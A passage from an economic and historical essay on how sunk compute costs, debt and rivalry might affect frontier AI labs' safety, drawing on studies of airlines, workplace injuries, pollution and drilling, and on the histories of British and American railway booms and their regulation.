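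A take-or-pay contract can have the same effect. Until a lab has used all the compute its minimum payment covers, running another experiment or serving another customer adds little or nothing to its bill.

If rivals invest anyway, competition gets fiercer. Two companies that have both bought their chips could push the price down towards 10, and neither would recover the 30 it had spent. Their future profits would shrink, and so would the franchise value that gives owners a reason to be careful. Each would also have plenty of chips and could do another training run at little extra cost.

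So far the largest companies don't seem to have deterred one another from investing, since the combined spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew during 2026. Their spending may have discouraged smaller companies from trying to build frontier models, but nobody can count the companies that decided not to try. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so any deterrent effect fades unless a company keeps buying more.

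Keeping new labs out could even make the race safer. In Gan's model, two competing labs would each put 11% of their compute into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe would be 53%. Those figures rise to 50% and 75% with three labs, and to 95% and 81% with four. Heavy investment brings no such benefit if it only adds to the capacity of labs that are already racing.

### Telling the explanations apart

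If rivalry matters most, labs with the same competitors should develop at about the same speed and loosen their safety commitments at about the same time, whether they are rich or deeply in debt. They should also slow down when a close competitor stumbles, even if their own bills haven't changed. If financial obligations matter more, the labs with the tightest finances should loosen their commitments first, especially before a large payment or a new funding round.

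Even if indebted and richer labs moved at the same speed, money could still be a cause, because one indebted lab could set a pace that richer labs felt they had to match. Knowing which lab sped up first would help settle this. Comparing Google with Anthropic can help separate rivalry from fixed obligations, but it can't show that sunk costs are harmless, since Google has sunk enormous sums into its own chips.

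How a lab rations scarce compute is another clue. Gan infers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company turns away some paying business to keep chips for research, so it must value that research more than the lost revenue. A lab worried mainly about this year's bills would sell more of that capacity. But Anthropic may still be thinking about money, since it needs better models to pay bills due later in the decade.

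If anything, Anthropic's delay points the other way. It began in November, the same month the company raised about $118 billion by selling shares, as one would expect if plenty of cash makes it easier to wait. But Amodei had been calling publicly for a slowdown since September, so he may have wanted the delay regardless of the money.

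## Whether debt and financial distress make companies less safe

Frontier labs are too few and too young for anyone to compare the safety records of indebted and debt-free ones, but economists have made such comparisons in older industries. On balance, companies that run short of money seem to become less safe, usually by a modest amount. Some studies find no effect, or the opposite one, and the reasons they differ help show which results might apply to AI.

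### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs). Using the same year's margin could have made losses look like the cause of accidents when they were the result, because crashes are expensive. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in aviation.

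An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline's better years with its own worse years. This counts against the explanation that some managers are bad at both making money and keeping planes safe.

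The link seemed strongest among smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear link among the largest. She then looked at incidents, hazards that stop short of an accident and are far more common. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones, but about 1% more at the largest. That last figure is hard to interpret because careful airlines may report more incidents. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may differ because they can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

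Her results are more about profits than debt. When she added a measure of how easily airlines could pay their interest, small carriers with less trouble paying it reported more incidents, which she found hard to explain. Georges Dionne and colleagues found in 1997 that leverage affected accidents only among airlines whose debts exceeded their assets.

In a 1986 study of the major American airlines of the 1960s, Devra Golbe found no significant link between profits and accidents. Rose replied that accidents are too rare for such a small sample to reveal a link. The average airline in her data had a fatal accident about once every six years, and when she split the data into shorter periods, her estimates became about half as precise.

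Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in the records of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For each 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. Madsen thinks managers push hardest when a target is just within reach. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012), he said the effects were "still very small" because flying was so safe to begin with. But if he is right, a study that only compares rich airlines with poor ones will miss the more dangerous group in the middle.

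Lost bags and late arrivals happen every day, so they are easier to study than crashes. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013), Gordon Phillips and Giorgio Sertsios found that airlines in financial distress did worse on both, then improved once they entered bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law stops most creditors from collecting while a company reorganises, which may leave an airline with cash to spend on service again. Quality could therefore suffer more in the months before a default than during it. Passengers notice a lost bag, though, so an airline has more reason to protect baggage handling than less visible maintenance.

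### Debt and injuries at work

The largest body of evidence concerns injuries to employees. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 American companies. The records included 43,721 yearly reports from individual workplaces such as factories and warehouses. Many workplaces appeared more than once, so Cohn and Wardlaw could track injuries at the same site as its owner's debts rose and fell.

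When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were about 5.6% higher the following year. About 4% of workers in the sample were injured each year, so a site with 1,000 employees would have had roughly two injuries on top of the usual 41. Injuries that kept people off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Cohn and Wardlaw note that these effects are larger than existing estimates of how much injuries fall after a safety inspection that ends in a fine. High debt preceded the injuries and did not follow them, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

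Rapid growth, for example, could still have led a company both to borrow and to become more dangerous. So Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected companies' workplaces with similar workplaces at other companies.

| Event | Companies affected | Implied change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer |
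| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more |
| Rising oil prices in the 2000s | Oil producers, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% fewer |

The percentages are for a very large change in yearly cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets. The tax holiday and the credit crisis changed companies' cash by less than a third of that, and their injury rates by only 2% to 3%.

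None of the three tests is perfect. Injuries at companies whose debt fell due in the crisis were already on a different trend, and the oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. The tax holiday gives the best comparison because the two groups looked similar beforehand. Cohn and Wardlaw do not consider the link between debt and injuries on its own to be strong evidence of causation. But the three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden factor is unlikely to explain all the results.

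Filer and Golbe reached the opposite conclusion in 2003, finding that companies with more debt had fewer violations of federal safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that this earlier sample was small and didn't follow the same companies over time. They also suggest that companies short of money may spend less on things inspectors don't check. For example, a manager can cut training and supervision without breaking a rule.

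Private equity buyouts are another test, because they usually leave the acquired company with much more debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after buyouts of listed American companies. One explanation is that the new owners freed managers from the stock market's short-term demands. Results were worse in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) estimated that private equity ownership raised the death rate of some short-stay patients by 11%, and found declines in nurse staffing. Buyouts change a company's managers and goals as well as its debts, so neither study isolates the effect of borrowing. Together they do show that safety can improve after a debt-funded buyout in one business and worsen in another. The difference may be that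 injuries to workers cost a factory money, while frail patients are poorly placed to judge a nursing home or leave it.

### Pressure from investors and lenders

A company can also face financial pressure when it is not close to default. When eBay missed analysts' earnings forecast for one quarter of 2004 by one cent per share, its stock fell 22%. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied whether managers trying to avoid such a fall neglect safety. Their sample covered 868 American companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace reports, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

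About one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that a gap remained after Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences between the companies. Injuries were more common at companies that cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and at companies where each employee produced more, which suggests longer hours or a faster pace.

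The gap was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) says each of these makes the cost of an injury harder to overlook. Companies that only just meet a forecast may differ from others in ways the data don't record, so the study can't show what the same managers would have done without a forecast to meet. But Madsen found a closely similar pattern in a different industry, using a different measure of harm.

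Analysts may improve safety as well as harm it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where the company's own governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers at these companies also talked about safety more often on calls with investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which exposes it to both analysts' forecasts and their scrutiny. But analysts can count injuries from published records, and they have no comparable figure for how thoroughly a lab tested a model.

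Lenders have more direct power than analysts. Loan agreements often contain covenants, promises such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand its money back, but it usually agrees to wait in return for a say in how the company spends. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that this intervention leads to more workplace injuries and illnesses, because lenders push the company to cut costs. Other researchers have found that monitoring by lenders benefits companies in other ways, so a lender can improve a company's finances while making its workplace more dangerous.

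### When business is too good

Companies can become less safe in a boom as well as when they are short of cash. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, by Charles, Johnson and colleagues, examines American metal mines, whose income rises and falls with world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries increased substantially and mines broke more safety rules. The mines had more money to spend on safety, but every hour spent on it also cost them more in lost production.

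This is compatible with Cohn and Wardlaw's results. The tax holiday gave companies cash without making an hour of production more valuable. Their oil test covered only oil producers' non-oil businesses, where a high oil price likewise meant more cash but no special reason to hurry. A higher copper price gives a mine both cash and a reason to hurry, and the second effect was evidently stronger.

Frontier labs have had both kinds of good fortune. Anthropic's share sales resemble the tax holiday, since they brought in cash without making the next model more urgent. Its growth in customers looks more like a rise in the price of copper. When more people want the product than the company can serve, each week of delay loses more revenue, and the company could make more money by moving chips or engineers from safety to other work.

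### Pollution and limited liability

Injured workers can claim compensation, demand higher wages or leave, so the employer bears part of the cost. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury costs a company about $99,000. Pollution is a closer parallel to an AI accident because it mostly harms people who have no dealings with the company.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) studies a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. The paper compares subsidiaries affected by the ruling with those that weren't, before and after the decision. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, even though production hadn't increased. The plants seem to have invested less in equipment and processes that reduce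 pollution, and the effect varied with how close they were to insolvency.

This is about as direct a test of the judgment-proof problem as real companies provide. The ruling changed the owners' chance of having to pay for the damage without changing their finances, and their behaviour shifted in the direction Shavell's theory predicts. The main weakness is that companies estimate and report their own emissions to the government.

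Qiping Xu and Taehyun Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found that companies released more toxic chemicals when they had trouble raising money and fewer when that trouble eased. The effect was stronger where regulators enforced the rules less strictly and outsiders watched less closely. Companies appeared to weigh the cost of cleaning up against the chance of a penalty, with those short of cash giving more weight to the immediate saving.

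### Hurrying without gambling

In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), Erik Gilje tested whether oil and gas companies close to distress gamble on riskier wells. Drilling in unexplored ground fails far more often than drilling next to a proven well, so the mix of the two shows how much risk a company is taking. Companies moved away from exploration as their ratio of debt to assets rose. They reduced risk most when they had bank loans, covenants or debt due soon, which suggests that their lenders were limiting the risks they took.

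*Drilling and Debt* (2020), by Gilje, Elena Loutskina and Daniel Murphy, found a different distortion. Among 69 oil and gas companies, those with high debts finished wells early and accepted lower long-run returns, especially just before renegotiating with their lenders. They did this because a producing well is better collateral than an unfinished one. Suppose a company can finish a well now for a profit of $10 million, or wait a year and make $12 million. Waiting is better at any ordinary interest rate, but a company that must renegotiate its loans in three months has a reason to finish now.

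So indebted drillers hurried but didn't gamble. Both choices reassured lenders, who want collateral soon and have little to gain from a lucky strike. The evidence on covenants and injuries also fits, because lenders can stop a company from risking their money while pushing it to cut costs in ways that endanger other people.

For a frontier lab, releasing a model early is like finishing a well early. A lab that needed a new funding round, or had to meet a revenue target to unlock an investor's money, might bring a launch forward as the drillers did. Its creditors would see prompt revenue as the cautious choice. If the shortened testing missed a dangerous ability, most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the negotiation. In that case, lenders' caution, which made the drillers safer borrowers, would do little to protect the public.

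### Which findings fit a frontier lab

The harm is greatest where outsiders can't easily judge quality. Patients can't measure a nursing home's staffing, and few neighbours can measure a factory's emissions. AI customers soon notice when a model makes mistakes, but they can't tell whether the lab tested it for two weeks or eight before deciding that it wouldn't help someone make a weapon. A lab could shorten the testing and still publish a respectable report, much as an indebted employer might cut training and still pass its inspections.

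Strong inspection seems to weaken the link between financial pressure and safety. The nuclear reactors Hausman studied, which became no less safe after they were sold, have government inspectors permanently on site. *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* found that freight rail became safer after the government relaxed its economic controls. Safety rules had mattered most while those controls weakened the railways' own reasons to operate safely. AI labs write much of their own safety rules, so they have more discretion than a reactor's owner. In this respect they are more like the smaller airlines, which Rose suggests may have been freer to vary their spending on safety.

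Distance from default also matters, and the largest labs look safer on this measure. Dionne and colleagues found that leverage affected accidents only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets, and Rose found little effect at the biggest carriers. Anthropic's cash keeps it far from having debts that exceed its assets for now. Even a company close to default may have a reason to protect its safety record. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, observed that failing airlines tended to merge with healthier ones instead of closing, and that an airline with a string of accidents would sell for less. A struggling lab could likewise hope to sell itself to a hyperscaler, which would pay less if the lab's reputation were badly damaged.

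A well-funded lab is therefore currently more like a copper mine in a boom, or a company one cent short of its forecast, than a failing airline, because the pressure on it comes from how much it could gain by moving quickly. If investment collapsed, that pressure might ease as customers disappeared, but the evidence on financial distress would become much more relevant to any lab that had run out of cash.

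### From frequent injuries to rare catastrophes

Almost all these studies count harms that happen often, because rare ones leave too little data. Suppose distress doubles a company's yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. With 1,000 company-years of records for healthy companies and another 1,000 for distressed ones, a researcher would expect one catastrophe in the first group and two in the second. Even if distress made no difference, chance alone would produce two or more in the second group about a quarter of the time. The frontier labs together have only a few dozen company-years of history, so distress could raise their risk this much without anyone being able to detect it.

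Preventing major accidents also takes different precautions from preventing common injuries. Hard hats and handrails, for example, don't stop pressure from building up in a refinery tower. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed cost-cutting, although BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world. In 2007 an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. An AI lab could similarly mistake progress in stopping its chatbot from giving rude or false answers for a sign that its models' more dangerous abilities were under control.

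It isn't clear whether the injury studies overstate or understate the danger of financial pressure at AI labs. A manager who cuts too much from everyday safety soon sees more injuries and can reverse the cut. A manager who cuts too much from catastrophe prevention will probably see nothing happen for years and may conclude that the spending was wasteful. That would make financial pressure more harmful for rare risks than for common ones. On the other hand, a single back injury doesn't ruin a company, whereas a catastrophe could destroy a lab and its founders' fortunes, so founders have a much stronger reason to protect spending on catastrophe prevention.

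In a 2015 working paper that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, Nie and Zhao found that Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt had more deaths in their mines. Such deaths are somewhat closer than sprains and cuts to the harms people fear from AI. But unlike a mine owner, who can learn from earlier explosions at other mines, a frontier lab has no previous AI catastrophe to learn from.

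## Railway booms in Britain and the United States

Britain in the 1840s and the United States after its Civil War both built railways faster than traffic could pay for them, and investors lost fortunes. Money spent on railways was even harder to recover than money spent on AI chips, because a bankrupt company could sell its locomotives but its tunnels and embankments had little other use. Railways also killed people often enough for governments to learn from the accidents. Both countries eventually passed laws on fares, accounts and safety, but the financial laws and the safety laws had different causes and sometimes came decades apart.

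### Britain's Railway Mania

A British railway company needed its own Act of Parliament before it could build, mainly so that it could force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 91 miles of line in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, nearly all of it from private investors. That was close to the government's whole budget of £50 million and equal to 6.7% of Britain's GDP. The capital expenditure that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 is a little over 2% of US GDP.

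Most of the new companies sold partly paid shares. An investor might pay £2 towards a £20 share and promise the other £18 whenever the company called for it. If a fully paid share rose to £22, the investor doubled their money. If it fell to £18, the investor lost the £2 and still owed the £18. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, calculated that people who bought new railway shares at issue in 1845 made an average of 107% on the first day of trading, after subtracting the market's return that day. Had they paid in full, they would have made about 7%. At the end of 1845, investors in 186 newly listed companies had promised £158.0 million and paid £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of the 186 railways.

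Railway shares roughly doubled in just under three years, according to the daily index Campbell and Turner constructed in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*. Then the companies began calling in the unpaid part of the price of their shares. Shareholders who couldn't pay sold these shares, or others to raise the cash, and prices fell further. Another index, cited in Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), dropped 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

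The underlying problem was that the new lines cost more and earned less than their promoters had forecast. They had typically promised to build for about £20,000 a mile, but the actual cost was 50% to 100% higher. The network grew from 2,536 miles in 1845 to 6,621 in 1850, while yearly revenue per mile fell from £3,470 to £2,080. Prospectuses had led investors to expect dividends of 7.9% on the money they paid in. According to Campbell, dividends on the new lines that opened peaked at 4.6% in 1849 and fell to 1.9% by the end of 1850.

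A partly paid share created a fixed obligation for the shareholder, while the companies themselves had fairly little debt. *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) found that companies authorised in 1845 and 1846 borrowed less than the legal limit of a third of their share capital. So the crash ruined many families but left most of the larger railways able to operate. In October 1848 several of them announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. They mostly finished the lines already under way, in line with textbook advice on sunk costs, because, as Odlyzko explains, a small return on a completed line was better than nothing from an abandoned one.

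### Gladstone's bill meets the companies

Critics had worried about railway monopolies well before the mania. In 1836 James Morrison, a businessman and MP, told the House of Commons that the first company between two towns would take the best route and could cut its charges until any rival gave up, then raise them again. He wanted Parliament to reserve the power to revise every company's rates, but MPs did not adopt this. In 1840 the government proposed to make railways open their accounts to officials. After heavy criticism in Parliament, it settled for totals of traffic and accidents, as Bailey (2003) recounts in *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain*.

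William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, tried again in 1844. He had some personal reason to be lenient, since his father owned shares worth £213,000, many of them in railways. An MP complained in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that the committee Gladstone proposed included twelve railway directors or shareholders. The equivalent committee in 1837 had included two. Even so, the committee recommended, by six votes to four, that the state should be able to buy future railways or cut their fares if they became very profitable.

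The companies united against the resulting bill. In July a deputation representing £50 million of invested capital asked the prime minister, Robert Peel, to delay it until the next year. Charles Russell, an MP and the chairman of the Great Western Railway, made the same request in the Commons. According to Hansard, he insisted that he did not want the bill rejected and that the companies wanted only time. Another MP, Robert Wallace, had heard that the railway interest planned to stop the debate by having it postponed if it couldn't win a vote. The Spectator reported that Gladstone blamed lawyers who hoped for work from the dispute.

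Some opponents of the bill had better reasons than self-interest. John Bright, a radical MP, pointed out that sixteen of its forty-eight clauses dealt with state purchase, which ministers could begin after fifteen years with a month's notice. The London and Birmingham Railway alone employed up to 2,000 people, and Bright feared that a government that controlled so many jobs would use them to win elections. According to Hansard, he also said that only four of the country's seventy railways paid dividends of 10%. Peel thought the companies' monopoly might be very great, and Bright quoted him in the same debate as advising them to save their strength.

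The Commons passed the bill on 25 July, after Gladstone had compromised. The final Act let the state buy a new railway only after 21 years, and only if Parliament first passed another Act to authorise the purchase. The government could also revise fares after 21 years if a line had been paying dividends of 10% or more, but this too needed further legislation. Neither provision applied to lines already running. The bill's benefit for poorer passengers survived intact. Each new line had to run at least one train a day with seats and protection from the weather, at no more than a penny a mile. Bailey (2004), in *The 1844 Railway Act*, describes nationalisation as a threat that hung over the railways until 1865, though the government never carried it out.

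In 1847 the companies treated this compromise as a promise that Parliament would leave them alone. When Edward Strutt, head of a new railway commission, proposed wider supervision of fares and new lines, opponents called it a breach of contract. Hansard's *Railways Bill* records Strutt's reply that since 1845 every railway's own Act had stated that Parliament could revise its fares. George Hudson, an MP and the country's most powerful railway chairman, was among those who presented petitions against the bill, which never became law.

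Sunk capital was central to the companies' case. In 1870 another MP and Great Western director, L. L. Dillwyn, argued that shareholders had invested on the terms Parliament set, so it would be wrong to add to their liabilities afterwards. The argument has some force, because once a company has built a line, a government could cut its fares almost to the cost of running the trains and the company would still run them. Investors who can't withdraw their money have good reason to fear new rules and to spend heavily on politics. But if Parliament had accepted the argument in full, it could never have tightened the rules in response to what it learned after the money was spent.

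### Trading votes on new lines

Parliament tried to keep MPs from voting for their own investments. It sorted the railway bills of 1845 and 1846 into groups and sent each group to a committee of five MPs. An MP couldn't sit on a committee judging a line that he had invested in or that crossed his constituency. But the rule still allowed two MPs to each judge a line the other wanted.

Esteves and Geisler Mesevage looked for evidence that MPs made such bargains. They listed who sat on each committee, which MPs had subscribed to which railways, and which constituencies each route crossed. From this they identified every pair or trio of MPs who could have traded favours. For example, Viscount Pollington, the MP for Pontefract, judged a line through Guildford. Ross Mangles, the MP for Guildford, had several thousand pounds invested in that line and judged one that would serve Pontefract. Both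 lines won approval.

One such case proves nothing, so the paper tests whether an MP's favoured lines did better when the lines favoured by his possible trading partners also did well, and finds that they did in both 1845 and 1846. The effect was large enough to account for about 37 extra railways in each session, or 34% of the lines approved in 1845 and 16% in 1846. MPs had chosen their investments long before they knew which committees they would sit on, so they couldn't have arranged the opportunities to trade in advance. The engineers at Gladstone's department had rated the 1845 projects, and allowing for their ratings made little difference to the result.

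The main weakness is that the committees didn't record how individual members voted, so the bargains have to be inferred from the pattern of approvals. MPs may also have had interests that the records don't show, though simulations in the paper suggest that this would make vote-trading look rarer than it was. Listed companies that could have benefited from a vote trade later sold for about 31% less than comparable ones. The paper puts investors' total losses from these lines at between a third of 1% and 1% of GDP, although some of that money went to landowners and contractors and was not lost to the country. The railway companies influenced Parliament without having to bribe anyone, because many MPs already wanted a line for their voters or their own portfolios, and a rule against conflicts of interest didn't stop them from helping each other.

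### Two crashes and one accounting law

In early 1849 shareholders discovered that Hudson had falsified accounts and taken money from his companies. Odlyzko argues that fraud like this hid the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them, since honestly run railways had overbuilt too. Hudson was a convenient scapegoat for investors who didn't want to examine their own mistakes.

After the scandal, a House of Lords committee investigated and recommended independent audits of railway accounts, but the companies opposed auditors with government backing, and Parliament passed no such law. Another railway boom followed in the 1860s and added about as much mileage as the first. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) attributes it partly to opaque accounting and relaxed regulation. In 1866 the large London finance house Overend, Gurney and Company collapsed, and several heavily indebted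 railways failed. Two years later Parliament finally required every railway to publish its accounts in a standard form.

### Inspectors, brakes and Armagh

Safety regulation began before the mania and developed separately from it. An Act of 1840 let government inspectors examine new lines before they opened and investigate accidents. The new Railway Department had a staff of three, made up of a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer. In May 1842 a train derailed and caught fire near Versailles, killing more than fifty people, many of them locked in their carriages. British MPs were then debating a second safety bill. According to Hansard, one MP opposed a ban on locked doors partly because the second-class carriages at Versailles had been open at the top, and Gladstone objected to another's proposal to make companies display their fares because the bill's purpose was public safety. The bill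 became law that summer and allowed inspectors to postpone the opening of an unsafe line.

This power mattered during the mania, when a company whose shareholders had little left to invest badly needed revenue from its unfinished lines. It is hard to tell whether such companies became less safe. They don't seem to have built much more cheaply, since the industry's average construction cost was about £35,000 a mile both before and after the crash, though an average could hide savings on particular lines. Bailey notes that the inspectors certified only that a line met the legal requirements, not that it was well built, which drew criticism of the department after the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879 with a train and 75 people on it.

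By then inspectors had spent decades urging the companies to adopt three improvements. The block system divides a line into sections and allows only one train in each section at a time, whereas many railways just waited a few minutes between trains. Interlocking connects signals and points so that a signalman can't set them in conflict. Continuous automatic brakes act on every carriage and come on by themselves if the train breaks apart. Companies objected to the cost and said that compulsion would freeze designs that were still improving. They also warned that if officials chose the equipment, managers would feel less responsible for accidents. Many officials at the Board of Trade agreed with the last point, so for years the government only asked companies to report their progress.

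Most of the large English companies installed much of this equipment, but others lagged. On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so the engine could take the front ones over the top. The train's brakes weren't automatic, so uncoupling released them at the back. The rear carriages rolled down the hill into the train behind, and 80 people died, many of them children. Eleven weeks later a new Act gave the government power to impose all three improvements on passenger lines.

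The companies that resisted compulsory installation in the 1870s and 1880s did so because the equipment was expensive and the law allowed them to. Lack of money doesn't explain the delay very well, because many of them were paying steady dividends and the mania was forty years in the past.

### American land grants, bonds and bankruptcies

American railroads relied much more on government help and on debt. Between 1850 and 1871 the federal government granted them about 130 million acres of land, which they could sell to settlers or borrow against. It also lent the two companies building the first line to the Pacific between $16,000 and $48,000 in bonds for each mile, depending on the terrain. Lending by the mile rewarded longer routes and faster construction, and the companies later had to rebuild parts of the line.

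The Pacific railroad also led to the period's most notorious lobbying scandal. Insiders at the Union Pacific, one of the two companies, controlled a construction firm called Crédit Mobilier and had the railroad pay it inflated prices. One of them, the congressman Oakes Ames, sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress in 1867 and 1868, hoping to discourage them from investigating. The *New York Sun* exposed the arrangement in 1872, and the House censured Ames and one other member. The shares gave legislators a financial interest they hadn't had before, unlike the vote trading in Britain, where MPs were helping railways they already favoured.

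The American network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1873. That September, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it couldn't sell enough bonds for another transcontinental line, the Northern Pacific. Dozens of railroads then defaulted. An even larger boom followed in the 1880s, and after the panic of 1893 court-appointed receivers were running almost a quarter of the country's railroad mileage. Disappointing returns often bankrupted American railroads because they owed interest to bondholders, whereas British railways could stop paying dividends to their shareholders.

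Scarce capital had affected the safety of American railways from the start. Mark Aldrich's history *Death Rode the Rails* (2006) describes how American companies built long lines for light traffic as cheaply as they could, with single tracks, sharp curves and wooden bridges, and had worse accident records than British railways. The companies chose to economise on construction and were not reacting to financial distress. Building cheaply also brought trains to places that would otherwise have waited years for them. The American accident record is the clearest sign from the two booms that a shortage of money made railways more dangerous.

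### Price wars and the farmers' revolt

A railroad spends nearly the same on interest and upkeep whether its trains are full or empty, so competing railroads could fall into the same kind of price war as two companies that have already bought their AI chips. Railroads also had many customers with no alternative, and charged them higher rates to make up for the price wars.

Suppose a railroad needs $1 million a year for interest and upkeep, and each ton of freight costs it another $2 to carry. It hauls 500,000 tons between two cities that a rival also serves, and competition holds the rate there to $3. After carrying costs, that traffic leaves $500,000 for interest and upkeep. The other $500,000 has to come from 100,000 tons of grain from towns that only this railroad reaches, so it charges them $7 a ton. The farmers pay more than twice as much as the city merchants, though their grain travels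 a shorter distance. If the railroad goes bankrupt, its receiver can suspend the interest payments and cut the city rate further, which may bankrupt the solvent rival too.

Farmers and small-town merchants demanded laws against this. Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin set maximum rates, created commissions to supervise the railroads, or did both. These became known as the Granger laws, after the Grange, a farmers' association, but the historian George Miller argued in *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971) that merchants did at least as much to get them passed.

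The companies challenged the regulation in court and lost in 1877, when the Supreme Court upheld states' power to regulate businesses that served the public. They had more success withholding investment. The heads of Wisconsin's two largest railroads told the governor in 1874 that they would not obey the state's new rates, and when the courts ruled against them, they cut back on new construction. The crash of 1873 had already made investors wary, which helped the railroads win looser regulation. Wisconsin replaced its law with a much weaker one in 1876, and Minnesota and Iowa also retreated. The railroads could not move the capital they had sunk into existing track, but states that wanted more track still needed their cooperation.

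### Did the railroads want federal regulation?

In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't set rates on journeys that crossed state lines, which included most long-distance freight. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act a few months later. It required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates and publish them, and generally banned them from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. It also prohibited pools, in which rival railroads shared out traffic or revenue to avoid price wars. A new Interstate Commerce Commission heard complaints, but it needed the courts to enforce its orders. By 1905 it had lost fifteen of the sixteen rate cases that reached the Supreme Court.

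Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads were among the most important supporters of federal control. Their pools kept collapsing because any member could gain by secretly cutting its prices and no court would enforce the agreement. Many executives hoped that a federal agency would stop the price cutting and protect them from harsher state laws. Kolko cited railroad presidents' statements in favour of federal legislation, and the railroads' later support for a 1903 law against the secret discounts that large customers extracted from them.

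Robert Harbeson replied in 1967 that the railroads mainly wanted legal pooling, which the Act prohibited. Edward Purcell found the same year that businessmen disagreed widely about regulation, and that many merchants and other shippers had pressed for it because they wanted lower or fairer rates. After Congress strengthened the commission in 1906, the commission held rates down while costs rose. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin blamed it for starving the railroads of capital, an unlikely outcome if the railroads had captured it.

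The critics have the better account of who won in 1887, but Kolko was right that the companies' attitude changed. Once they could no longer prevent regulation, a weak national commission suited many of them better than a dozen hostile states. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised one railroad president not to try to get the commission abolished. Olney explained that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

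### Couplers and brakemen

The Interstate Commerce Act did not directly address safety, but the commission soon began collecting accident figures, which showed that more than 2,000 railroad workers were dying every year. Brakemen had some of the most dangerous jobs. They stood between moving freight cars to join them with a link and pin, and ran along the roofs in all weather to turn the brakes by hand.

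Inventors had already solved both problems. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer brake every car from the engine, and Eli Janney's coupler locked automatically when two cars met. Railroads fitted air brakes to most passenger trains fairly quickly but were much slower to fit them to freight trains. Passenger accidents frightened customers and led to expensive lawsuits, whereas courts usually held that brakemen had accepted the risks of the job. Freight cars also travelled over many companies' lines, so a railroad that bought new couplers gained little until its neighbours bought compatible ones. The industry's engineers agreed on a standard coupler in 1887, but many companies were slow to install it.

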